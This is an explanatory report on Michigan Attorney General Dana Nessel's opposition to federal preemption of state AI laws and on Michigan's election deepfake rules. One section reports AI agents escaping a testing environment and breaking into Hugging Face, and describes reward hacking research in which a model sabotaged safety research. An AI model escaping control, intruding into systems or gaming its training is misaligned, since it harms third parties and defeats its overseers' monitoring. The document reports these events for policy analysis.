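# Dana Nessel on State AI Laws and Federal Preemption

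## Dana Nessel, her office and the federal attempts to block state AI laws

Dana Nessel is the attorney general of Michigan, the state's chief law enforcement officer. She is a Democrat who took office on January 1, 2019, and leaves in January 2027. During her second term, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House tried several times to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. Nessel joined attorneys general of both parties in letters opposing these attempts.

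Nessel studied at the University of Michigan, earned her law degree at Wayne State University in Detroit, and worked as a prosecutor in Wayne County before going into private practice. In 2012 two women, April DeBoer and Jayne Rowse, sued Michigan because its law kept them from jointly adopting their children. The suit grew into a challenge to the state's ban on same-sex marriage, with Nessel as lead lawyer. The US Supreme Court decided it in 2015 together with *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which legalized same-sex marriage nationwide.

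Voters elected Nessel attorney general in 2018 with 49 percent of the vote and again in 2022 with 53 percent. Corey and Vincent (2026) report in *Dana Nessel defends her record* that her office convicted nine clergymen of abuse and won more than $1.5 billion from opioid manufacturers. Her office also sued the federal government many times. Michigan limits attorneys general to two terms. In November 2026, the Associated Press projected that Eli Savit, a Democrat and the prosecutor of Washtenaw County, had won the race to succeed her, according to FOX 17's *Democrat Eli Savit to win Michigan's attorney general race, AP projects* (2026). Savit plans to continue some of her suits against the Trump administration, McNamara (2026) reported in *Michigan's next attorney general plans departure from Washtenaw County Prosecutor's Office*.

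Savit will have less freedom to bring new lawsuits. Corey and Vincent report that a recent Michigan law bars Nessel's successor from suing the federal government without permission from state lawmakers. That could matter for AI because a state's attorney general would ordinarily bring any court challenge to a federal condition on the state's funding.

### What the office can do about AI

Michigan's attorney general enforces laws but cannot pass them. The legislature has to pass any state law on chatbots or deepfakes, and the governor has to sign it. The attorney general can ask for a bill, suggest wording and testify for it.

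Nessel's strongest power is to sue. On October 14, 2026, attorneys general from eight states filed separate, coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the suits rest on state laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and that their core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The suits did not require a statute written for AI. Michigan has a similar law, the Michigan Consumer Protection Act, though exemptions limit its reach.

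Before suing a company, an attorney general can investigate it, including by seeking documents and testimony. She can also prosecute crimes, such as using a cloned voice to steal from a retiree, although county prosecutors bring most criminal cases in Michigan.

Her other tools have no legal force. She can warn the public about new kinds of scams, and she can join multistate letters, in which several attorneys general state a common position or put a company on notice. Many of these letters go out through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), a nonpartisan body. In one such letter, 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

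### Preemption and related terms

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law, either because Congress says so or because the two conflict. If Congress barred states from setting testing rules for AI models, a state's testing law would lose its force when the federal act took effect.

In this debate, a moratorium is a fixed-term ban on states enforcing their AI laws. A statute requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines would remain law, but the attorney general could not sue a company under it until the moratorium ended.

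A federal floor is a national minimum standard that states may exceed. If Congress required AI companies to report serious accidents within fifteen days, a state could still require reports within three days, unless Congress made its rule a ceiling, which states may not exceed.

A generally applicable law covers conduct whether or not it involves AI. A fraud statute, for example, applies to a man who imitates a grandson's voice on the telephone, with or without software. Proposals to preempt state AI laws often exempt laws of this kind, so how much power an attorney general would lose under a given proposal depends partly on how much she can do with the older statutes.

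### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation to the budget bill that contained most of President Trump's domestic program. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems," meaning software that scores or classifies people to guide or replace a human decision. The moratorium exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that treated AI the same as comparable technologies. The version that the House passed by a single vote also exempted provisions that carried criminal penalties.

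The word "enforce" meant that the bill's restriction fell on offices like Nessel's. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but states could not have enforced most of them through civil action until 2035. The bill also set no national AI rules to replace the state laws it suspended.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority but allows only provisions with a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. States that wanted a share of new federal funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. At the end of June, he and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a milder version that would last five years and exempt areas such as child safety. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within days and moved to strike the whole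 provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

That margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to strike the provision after the compromise collapsed, and within five months Republican leaders were again trying to block state AI laws.

### The defense bill

They next turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill. Congress passes one every year, so an unrelated measure attached to it stands a better chance than it would alone. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering adding a ban on state AI laws to the NDAA. Trump publicly called for one federal standard and named the defense bill as a way to get it.

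Leaders never publicly settled on a text, so opponents, including the attorneys general who wrote to Congress that month, could not tell whether they faced only a moratorium or a national standard with some rules of its own. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for the measure, and Congress passed the bill without a ban on state AI laws.

### The executive order of December 11, 2025

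Within days, Trump issued an executive order. Such an order can instruct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state statute. As lawyers pointed out in ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted against them. The order's stated aim, as quoted by LawAI, was a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI," which it pursued through lawsuits, money and a request for legislation.

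An AI Litigation Task Force inside the Justice Department was to bring the lawsuits. Its "sole responsibility," as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), is to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, the task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, which courts have long read as an implied limit on the states, and a state rule that dictates how a company elsewhere builds its product may exceed that limit. The task force can also argue that existing federal law preempts a state law, or sue over any law that the US attorney general judges unlawful on other grounds.

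The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a review of state AI laws that identified "onerous" ones as targets. These had to include, at a minimum, laws that require models to alter their "truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. The first category mainly covers laws against algorithmic discrimination. The administration argues that a developer who must even out a model's results across racial groups may have to make the model less accurate.

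Trump's order also used federal funding to pressure states. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program is a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet service. Money left over after states pay to build networks, known as "non-deployment" funds, can go to uses such as broadband mapping or help with the cost of service. States with onerous AI laws would be ineligible for these funds, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025). Cruz had proposed a similar condition six months earlier, but he asked Congress to write it into law, while Trump told an agency to impose it on money Congress had already provided.

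Finally, Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and the order allowed other exemptions to be added. ZwillGen describes child safety as carved out of "federal preemption efforts," which is broader than the order's text. The exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

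### What the order had produced by late 2026

The Justice Department set up the task force in a memo dated January 9, 2026, which it pointed out to S&P Global. The first large case came in April. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9 over Colorado's SB24-205, which put disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies whose algorithms help decide matters such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to join the suit. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

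It is uncertain whether the intervention counts as the task force's work. Lawyers noted in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the announcement did not mention the task force and that the department's complaint left out the order's interstate commerce theory, but they thought the intervention could well be a product of the order. A further federal proposal in July still singled out the law, which Colorado had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

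In August the department took xAI's side again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which uses AI to turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government argue a point in a case without becoming a party. This case matters more for Nessel than the one over Colorado's law on business decisions, because it concerns sexual deepfakes, an area where attorneys general of both parties have asked for more laws.

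In November, the department created another AI task force, separate from the group formed to challenge state laws. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

Commerce moved more slowly. It missed the March 11 deadline for its review and still hadn't released a list when Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case, after April 24. The broadband notice was also due in March. According to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026), it was still unpublished on September 29, as was the wider guidance on how states may use the leftover money. The lack of guidance was holding up as much as $21 billion, and senators of both parties, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, had written to ask for it. The delay affected states whether or not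 they had passed an AI law, so by then the condition had not penalized any particular state.

No Michigan law was among the publicly known targets. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that the order names only Colorado's act, and the two cases the Justice Department entered concerned Colorado and Minnesota. Michigan was exposed through the unpublished list and the broadband money.

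### The draft Great American AI Act

The fourth attempt was the first to offer states something in exchange. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members of each party as co-sponsors. Section 121 would impose a three-year ban on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would preserve generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, such as the right to sue for negligence, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

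Because it is limited to development, this preemption is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. A law that tells a company how to test a model before release regulates development, while a law against publishing a fake recording of a candidate regulates use of the finished product and should survive. Rules for companion chatbots would be harder to classify, since a requirement that a chatbot never encourage self-harm governs a product on sale and also, in practice, how its maker trains it. The state laws most directly affected would be those on the most advanced, or "frontier," models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with such laws in California and New York and with an Illinois bill then awaiting signature, but the comparison does not include Michigan.

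In return, the draft contains federal rules under which outside auditors would assess AI models and employees who reported violations of federal AI law would be protected from retaliation. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, state attorneys general could choose to receive every audit report, and the auditors could refer violations to them. An attorney general would lose, for three years, the power to enforce her own state's rules on model development, but she would gain company information that she now has to fight to get.

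The White House, which had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, had doubts about the draft, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The sponsors had released it as a discussion draft, to get comments before formally introducing a bill. On July 23 the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was developed from the same framework and covers the oversight of advanced models. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

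Neither measure appears to have advanced by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the next Congress. Any new version will come after Nessel has left office.

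## Her argument for keeping state power over AI

Nessel and other attorneys general signed three multistate letters to ask Congress to leave state AI laws in force. They wrote the first two, dated May 16 and November 25, 2025, to oppose particular attempts to block those laws. In the third, dated September 23, 2026, and announced the next day, they also asked Congress to regulate AI development itself. Other attorneys general led all three letters, so most of the reasoning is shared. Nessel's individual contribution is a short statement that her office published each time.

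### The letters and their signers

In the May letter, the attorneys general asked Congress to remove the ten-year moratorium that House Republicans had just added to the budget bill. Republicans Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire led the letter with Democrats Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) lists 40 signatories. Nessel's office counted 39 in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (2025), whose list omits South Carolina.

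Nessel called it "irresponsible and dangerous" to strip states of the power to act, "especially in the absence of any federal protections." The word "especially" suggests that she would have opposed the ban even with federal protections in place, but thought their absence made it worse.

By November the proposed ban on state AI laws had moved to the defense bill, and Trump supported it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). The attorneys general of New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah, again two from each party, led the opposition. The National Association of Attorneys General listed 36 signers. They asked Congress to reject the ban and work with the states on federal protections. In a statement that ran in The Alpena News' *Nessel pushes back on potential state AI law ban*, Nessel said of AI that "every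 possible avenue should remain open to shield people from its harms," without making this conditional on what Congress had or hadn't done.

Letitia James of New York, a Democrat, led the September 2026 letter. Its 26 signers came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa.

Republican support shrank. Fifteen Republicans signed in May 2025, eleven in November and one, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma, in September 2026. Part of the fall came from a change of subject, from defending state power to asking for new federal regulation, which is harder for a conservative to do. Republicans were still worried about AI companies. Mack (2026) reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking* that 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in August 2026, telling him to preserve records about an AI agent that had hacked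 another company. Drummond's office was the only one to join both that letter and James's.

### The harms, and what federal law already covers

The 2025 letters rest on four claims: AI is already harming residents, Congress has not enacted comprehensive protections, states have passed targeted laws and can act sooner than Congress, and a ban would remove those laws without replacing them.

In November, the attorneys general pointed to chatbots that had fed users' delusions or encouraged self-harm, to inappropriate conversations with children, and to scams in which a caller poses as a grandchild in trouble. Most of this evidence consists of individual cases and news reports, so it doesn't establish how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits that the attorneys general themselves expected in health care and public safety. But serious cases are enough for their purpose, because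 attorneys general routinely act on individual cases, and the moratorium would have stayed in force for ten years however common the harms became.

The claim about Congress is more open to dispute. Nessel's phrase about the absence of "any" federal protections went too far, because federal law did cover some of this conduct in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. The Federal Communications Commission had ruled in 2024 that its robocall limits apply to cloned voices. Three days after the May letter, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

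Her office's November release made the more careful claim that the federal government had enacted no "comprehensive" protections, and that claim is accurate. None of those federal rules required a developer to test a model before releasing it. A state attorney general also can't sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, so a federal agency decides whether to bring a case against a company that violates it.

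Supporters of the moratorium replied that a pause would give Congress room to write a national framework before the states had regulated most of the field themselves. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* sets out that case. But the moratorium gave Congress no deadline for a framework, and companies that had ten years free of most state AI rules would have had little reason to press for federal ones. Congress did not pass a framework in the 17 months after the Senate struck the moratorium, although nobody can know whether a pause would have made it move faster.

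### Fifty sets of rules

The most serious objection to state AI laws is the cost of having many of them. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have asked for national standards instead of a 50-state patchwork. Trump made the same case in a post on November 18, 2025, writing that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine" (quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025).

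The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how the laws differ. The Future of Privacy Forum found that California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A company can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours. Different definitions cause more trouble because the company has to work out for each state whether an event counts as an incident. A large developer can pay lawyers to do that, but a small firm selling hiring software in thirty states will find it harder.

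Phil Weiser, one of the leaders of the May letter, conceded much of this. He did not sign the November letter and wrote to Congress separately. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he warned that state action on AI risked "a patchwork quilt of obligations." He gave the law in his own state, Colorado, as an example because it imposed costs on businesses that use AI for decisions such as hiring. He argued that states should improve bad laws and that Congress should not block all state AI laws. Colorado has since repealed its law without a federal ban, though xAI and the Justice Department had gone to court over the law.

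Colorado's experience also weakens the claim that state laws are targeted. Most of the laws that the attorneys general listed in November are targeted. They cover deepfakes, deception of voters, spam calls, software that landlords use to set rents, and telling customers when they are dealing with AI. But Colorado's law reached across lending, education and employment, so the list isn't representative of everything states have passed.

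Michigan's record on speed is mixed. In May 2025 Nessel's office cited two bills on sexual deepfakes that the state House had passed in April. They were law by November, which is quick for a legislature, but Congress passed the Take It Down Act while they were still pending. The argument that states act faster is stronger for chatbots and advanced models, where states have enacted rules and Congress has only debated them.

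Some states also have far more influence than others. California has gone furthest, with requirements that took effect in 2026. Companies must disclose information about their training data and provide ways to detect AI-generated content, and major developers must also explain how they would limit catastrophic risks. Companies are unlikely to build separate models for California and Michigan, so California's rules can shape products used by Michigan residents, who had no vote on them.

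Nessel does not answer this objection in her statements. She has argued that states must be able to protect their own residents, which supports a Michigan law against making a fake nude of someone in Michigan better than it supports a California law on how a company develops a model for the whole country. Her side can reply that Michigan residents benefit from a safer model no matter who wrote the rule, and that companies can already use the constitutional limit on state regulation of interstate commerce to challenge a state that overreaches. Even so, her argument is stronger for laws on how people use AI than for laws on how companies build it.

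### What the moratorium would have left in place

Skrmetti's office exaggerated when it warned that a moratorium on state AI laws would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level." To Kelley Drye's lawyers, the May 2025 text did not appear intended to affect laws that treat AI and other products alike, such as state bans on unfair and deceptive practices. An attorney general could still have sued a chatbot company for false advertising. Eight states relied on laws of this kind when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, which suggests that the moratorium would have left attorneys general with much of their power.

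The states would still have lost some of their power over AI. The attorneys general argued in May that the text could block parts of general privacy laws, such as a consumer's right to opt out of certain automated decisions and a company's duty to assess the risks of high-risk profiling. Older laws also leave gaps. A consumer protection act is little help against a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, because the teenager has sold nothing and deceived no customer. General laws mostly let a state act after someone has been hurt, whereas a law written for AI can require a company to test or disclose something beforehand. In November the attorneys general described new, narrow AI laws as a complement to the old consumer statutes, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*.

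The version of the moratorium that the House passed six days after Nessel's statement exempted provisions with criminal penalties. The new crime in Michigan's deepfake bills, her own example, would therefore probably have been exempt. The bills' civil provisions were at greater risk of preemption.

A narrower version of the premise is accurate. The moratorium would have suspended most civil enforcement of AI-specific state laws for ten years and contained no federal protections to replace them, which was a good reason to oppose it.

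### When Congress offers something in return

Nessel's argument is not a reason to oppose every form of preemption. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would ban state laws about model development for three years, but it would also require large developers of advanced models to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Outside auditors would check their compliance every six months. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents to a federal center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation could cost up to $1 million, with every day counting as a new violation, and state attorneys general could ask a court to order a company to stop.

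The draft would have replaced state laws with federal protections. It would mainly have displaced other states' laws on advanced models, so Michigan would have given up little. Residents of states without such laws would have gained protection.

Weiser had already described a similar bargain, writing that Congress could appropriately preempt state regulation if the federal framework was "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. A person could therefore accept everything in the May 2025 letter and still support the draft, or at least a stronger version of it.

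Opponents of the draft need a different argument, and they can find a reasonable one in its details. Its reporting deadline is looser than New York's for most incidents, and its fines may be lower than those in New York and Illinois, where a repeat violation can cost $3 million. Its definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in the state laws, leaves out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. What counts as "development" is also unclear, especially for chatbot rules, and courts would have to decide. Congress could meet these objections by writing a stronger, clearer federal law.

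### The Hugging Face incident and the September 2026 letter

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged incidents involving their own agents.

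The attorneys general focused their September letter on these events. According to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026), they accused OpenAI of failing to monitor its agents adequately and of playing down what had happened. Nessel's office was slightly blunter than some of its partners. It wrote that the agents' actions "would have constituted criminal conduct" had a human committed them, while Illinois added "likely" to the same sentence. The Alpena News published the Michigan release as *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

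Her office also called the agents' behavior "a direct result of their training" through reinforcement learning. In this method, developers have a model attempt many tasks, rewarding successes and penalizing failures, which makes the rewarded behavior more common. The attorneys general argued that this pushes models toward reckless ways of finishing a task.

Researchers have documented this mechanism for years. They call it reward hacking when a model finds a way to score well that its designers did not intend. Anthropic's researchers reported in late 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in unrelated ways, including sabotaging safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. So reinforcement learning can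 produce this sort of conduct, and how developers set up the training affects how far it spreads.

"Direct result" is also too strong because a developer can use reinforcement learning to penalize a model for breaking into systems, and because the attorneys general also blamed OpenAI's monitoring in the Hugging Face case, which is a separate failure from the training. Their demands are consistent with this more modest account, since they asked Congress to have models tested and incidents investigated and did not ask it to restrict reinforcement learning.

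### The five demands

The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what the signers wanted in any federal law. The first item is federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks so that regulators can compare models. Under the draft Great American AI Act, federally licensed private auditors would do much of that work.

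They also wanted the government to lead the response to AI incidents and publish its findings, roughly as federal investigators do after a plane crash. This demand follows from their complaint that OpenAI disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki site only after news reports about it. A company that investigates itself decides how much the public learns. The draft act relied on confidential reporting to a federal center, so it would probably not have satisfied them.

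The attorneys general also asked for experienced safety leaders at the companies who could make critical decisions "unburdened by profit maximization." They thought the companies might be able to prevent these harms on their own, but wrote that "their incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed." Such a rule is difficult to write because, although Congress can require a company to appoint a safety officer and protect that person from dismissal, the officer will still work for a business that earns money by releasing models.

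The most ambitious demand is for international cooperation to pace the advance of AI and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The attorneys general supported it by quoting Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. If rival countries agreed to cooperate, that would answer the usual objection to slowing down, which is that a country doing so alone will fall behind. The attorneys general noted that at least one Chinese lab had reported an incident similar to OpenAI's. They said little about how to bring such cooperation about. Congress can press for a treaty and pass the laws to carry it out, and the Senate has to consent by a two-thirds vote, but negotiating it is up to the president.

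Nessel endorsed this demand by signing, but she did not address it in her own statement. There she spoke of "guardrails" and "a meaningful process of oversight," and objected to letting large technology companies regulate themselves.

Nessel did take up the last demand, that federal law not preempt state laws and that state officials have full authority to enforce the federal rules. She said she wanted federal oversight "while allowing states to retain the ability to protect their residents." Meeting that demand would make federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed, and both state and federal officials would enforce it.

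The case for letting states enforce the federal statute is strong. Connecticut Daily Intel reported that the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for federal AI regulation, and an administration that dislikes a law can decline to enforce it. If Michigan's attorney general can sue under the statute, companies can't count on going unpunished when federal officials don't act. State enforcement also adds no new rules for companies to follow, so the complaint about a patchwork of state laws hardly applies.

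State rules are harder to justify once Congress has acted. If federal experts already test a model and federal investigators already examine its failures, a second set of requirements from California or New York will add less safety relative to its cost than it did when there was no federal law. The best reply is that Congress may write a weak law and leave it unchanged for years while the technology changes. New York, for example, required more than the federal draft did by setting a 72-hour deadline. How persuasive this reply is depends on how strong the federal law is, but the signers asked for no preemption regardless.

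They may not all have felt equally strongly about it. Colorado was among the 26, although Weiser had told Congress during the defense bill fight that the best framework would preempt the states "in most areas." Because a joint letter is a compromise, a signature on it is weak evidence of what any one attorney general would refuse to give up. Nessel's own statements are better evidence, and in all three she defended the states' power to act without naming a federal law that would persuade her to give it up.

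## Deepfakes in elections, sexual images and child abuse material

When Nessel opposed the moratorium in May 2025, the Michigan Department of Attorney General cited Michigan's law on AI in political campaigns and the pending bills on sexual deepfakes. An older Michigan law on child sexual abuse material also covers computer-generated images.

Laws treat these kinds of deepfakes differently because they cause different harms. A fake video of a candidate does harm when voters believe it, so a clear label removes much of the problem. Fake pornography harms the woman it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. Child abuse material is illegal even to possess, but AI can now produce it without involving a real child, which complicates the constitutional basis for banning it.

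### Two rules for political deepfakes

Michigan became one of the first states to enact laws on AI in elections at the end of 2023, according to CSG Midwest's *Michigan, Minnesota laws ban ‘deep fakes’ in election campaigns* (2024). The four bills include a disclosure rule for political ads and a ban on some deceptive deepfakes in the 90 days before an election.

The disclosure rule requires anyone who distributes an ad for a candidate to state clearly if it uses generative AI. On television, the statement must appear for at least four seconds, according to a legislative analysis that Newsday quoted in 2023. Bridge Michigan reported that the fine is up to $250 for a first violation and up to $1,000 for later ones. The Department of State, not the attorney general, handles complaints.

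The 90-day ban is a criminal law. The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 265* (2023) applies to AI-made images, audio and video that falsely show a person saying or doing something, if a reasonable viewer would believe it. Distributing such material is a crime if all of the following are true:

- The distributor knows that it misrepresents the person shown.
- The distribution takes place within 90 days before an election.
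- The distributor intends to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and is reasonably likely to succeed.
- The distributor intends to change how people vote by making them believe the event was real, and is reasonably likely to succeed.

A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A repeat offense within five years of a conviction is a felony carrying up to five years in prison. The attorney general can also ask a court for a permanent order against the distributor, as can the person shown, a candidate the material harms, or a group that represents the voters it is likely to deceive.

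The ban expressly includes federal elections. The disclosure rule is narrower because it is part of the state's campaign finance law, which does not count people running for federal office as candidates, a Department of State spokeswoman told Bridge Michigan. A fake video in the 2026 US Senate race could therefore have violated the ban but not the disclosure rule.

### A fake video one week before an election

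Suppose that on October 27, 2026, a week before the election, a state Senate campaign releases a realistic AI video in which its opponent promises to close the local hospital. The campaign knows she never said this.

The ban does not apply if the video carries a proper disclaimer, so Nessel could not enforce it against the campaign, whatever the campaign intended. The disclaimer must state that the video is manipulated and that the events did not happen. It must stay readable on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as most of the other text. If the campaign altered real footage, the disclaimer must also direct viewers to the original. A four-second label might satisfy the disclosure rule and still leave the campaign open to prosecution under the ban. With the full disclaimer, the opponent could still sue for defamation, but would find it harder to show that viewers took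 the video as fact.

If the video has no disclaimer, the campaign has committed a crime. Nessel could go to court, but she probably could not get the video removed before the vote, because the law forbids preliminary injunctions, which are court orders that stop something while a case is pending. She would first have to win the whole case, with clear and convincing evidence that the campaign knew the video was false, and seven days is not enough time for that. A $500 fine probably won't discourage a campaign from releasing such a video, though the threat of jail may.

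Supporters who repost the video because they believe it commit no offense, since they do not know that it is false.

### Nessel's warnings and the lack of cases

Nessel has mostly responded to election deepfakes by informing voters. She opened a web page on the subject three weeks before the 2024 presidential election (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Launches Website to Combat Election Misinformation from AI*, 2024). Her office's guide, *Protecting Michigan Voters from AI-Generated Election Misinformation*, tells people to check claims with at least one official source and uses a video of Nessel as an example of something to verify. The guide also conflates the disclosure rule with the ban. It says that campaign ads must disclose AI and warns of "fines or jail time," although failing to disclose brings only a fine unless the ad also violates the ban.

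In July 2026, Nessel launched a broader election webpage with resources for reporting AI misinformation and a letter advising police on election law, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Launches 2026 Election Protection Webpage* (2026).

By then, Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor, had already used an AI version of Nessel in a campaign ad. The ad, released in June, showed him driving a tractor toward a fallen Governor Gretchen Whitmer, and the fake Nessel read the disclaimer at the end. The disclaimer addressed the deception but not the apparent threat. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democratic state representative who sponsored the law, told Bridge Michigan that legislators had not considered AI ads "inciting political violence" and that she would want to revisit it.

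A more direct test of the ban came before a special state Senate primary on February 3, 2026. Unlabeled AI videos on a website and a Facebook page showed Jason Tunney, a conservative Republican candidate married to a woman, kissing another man and speaking in front of pro-LGBTQ messages. Nessel's press secretary told Michigan News Source that the office was not investigating, while Tunney said the State Police were. His three Republican opponents denied involvement. The ban depends on what the distributor knew and intended, so investigators first have to identify the distributor.

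Nessel's office does not appear to have brought any case under the ban through the November 2026 election. The disclosure rule had drawn one complaint by July, about an ad attacking Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress. The group behind the ad denied using AI. The small number of complaints could mean that campaigns are complying, as Nesbitt did, or that few people know where to complain.

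### The First Amendment objection

Political speech has the strongest constitutional protection, and that protection extends to many false statements. Federal judges have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on this ground.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But the state's deepfake law singled out speech by its subject and punished fakes that hurt candidates but not ones that flattered them. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of reaching its goal, and the law failed. Mendez also rejected California's comparison of its law to the rules on defamation and fraud, partly because the state did not have to show that a fake had injured anyone.

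Hawaii's law was closer to Michigan's. It defined deceptive media in nearly the same words and also exempted media with a disclaimer. The plaintiffs were the *Babylon Bee*, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post an AI image of Trump endorsing the state's governor and refused to label it. Readers have sometimes mistaken the *Bee*'s jokes for news, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), so a test based on what a reasonable viewer would believe gives satirists limited protection, and adding a label spoils the joke. Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the plaintiffs on January 30, 2026, and permanently blocked the law, according to Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026).

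Michigan's ban has some of the same weaknesses. It contains no exemption for satire, and it too applies only to fakes meant to harm a candidate. Its best defense is that prosecutors must prove an intent to deceive voters, which satirists ordinarily lack. Hawaii punished people who recklessly disregarded the risk of swaying voters, which could include a satirist who knew that some readers might miss the joke. Michigan's restriction also lasts 90 days, while Hawaii's ran from February to the November election. California let anyone who received a deceptive fake sue for damages, while Michigan lets only certain people sue, and only for an injunction.

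Defenders of these laws often reply that disclosure rules and narrow bans can survive in court. The Hawaii ruling weakens their argument about disclosure, because the plaintiffs could have avoided liability by adding a label and won anyway. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) treated it as a case about compelled disclaimers. But a short label on a campaign ad, backed by a small fine, is easier to defend than a criminal ban that a speaker can avoid only by adding a large label. The Supreme Court upheld disclaimer requirements for election ads in *Citizens United* in 2010. Michigan's disclosure rule resembles those requirements and will probably survive a challenge.

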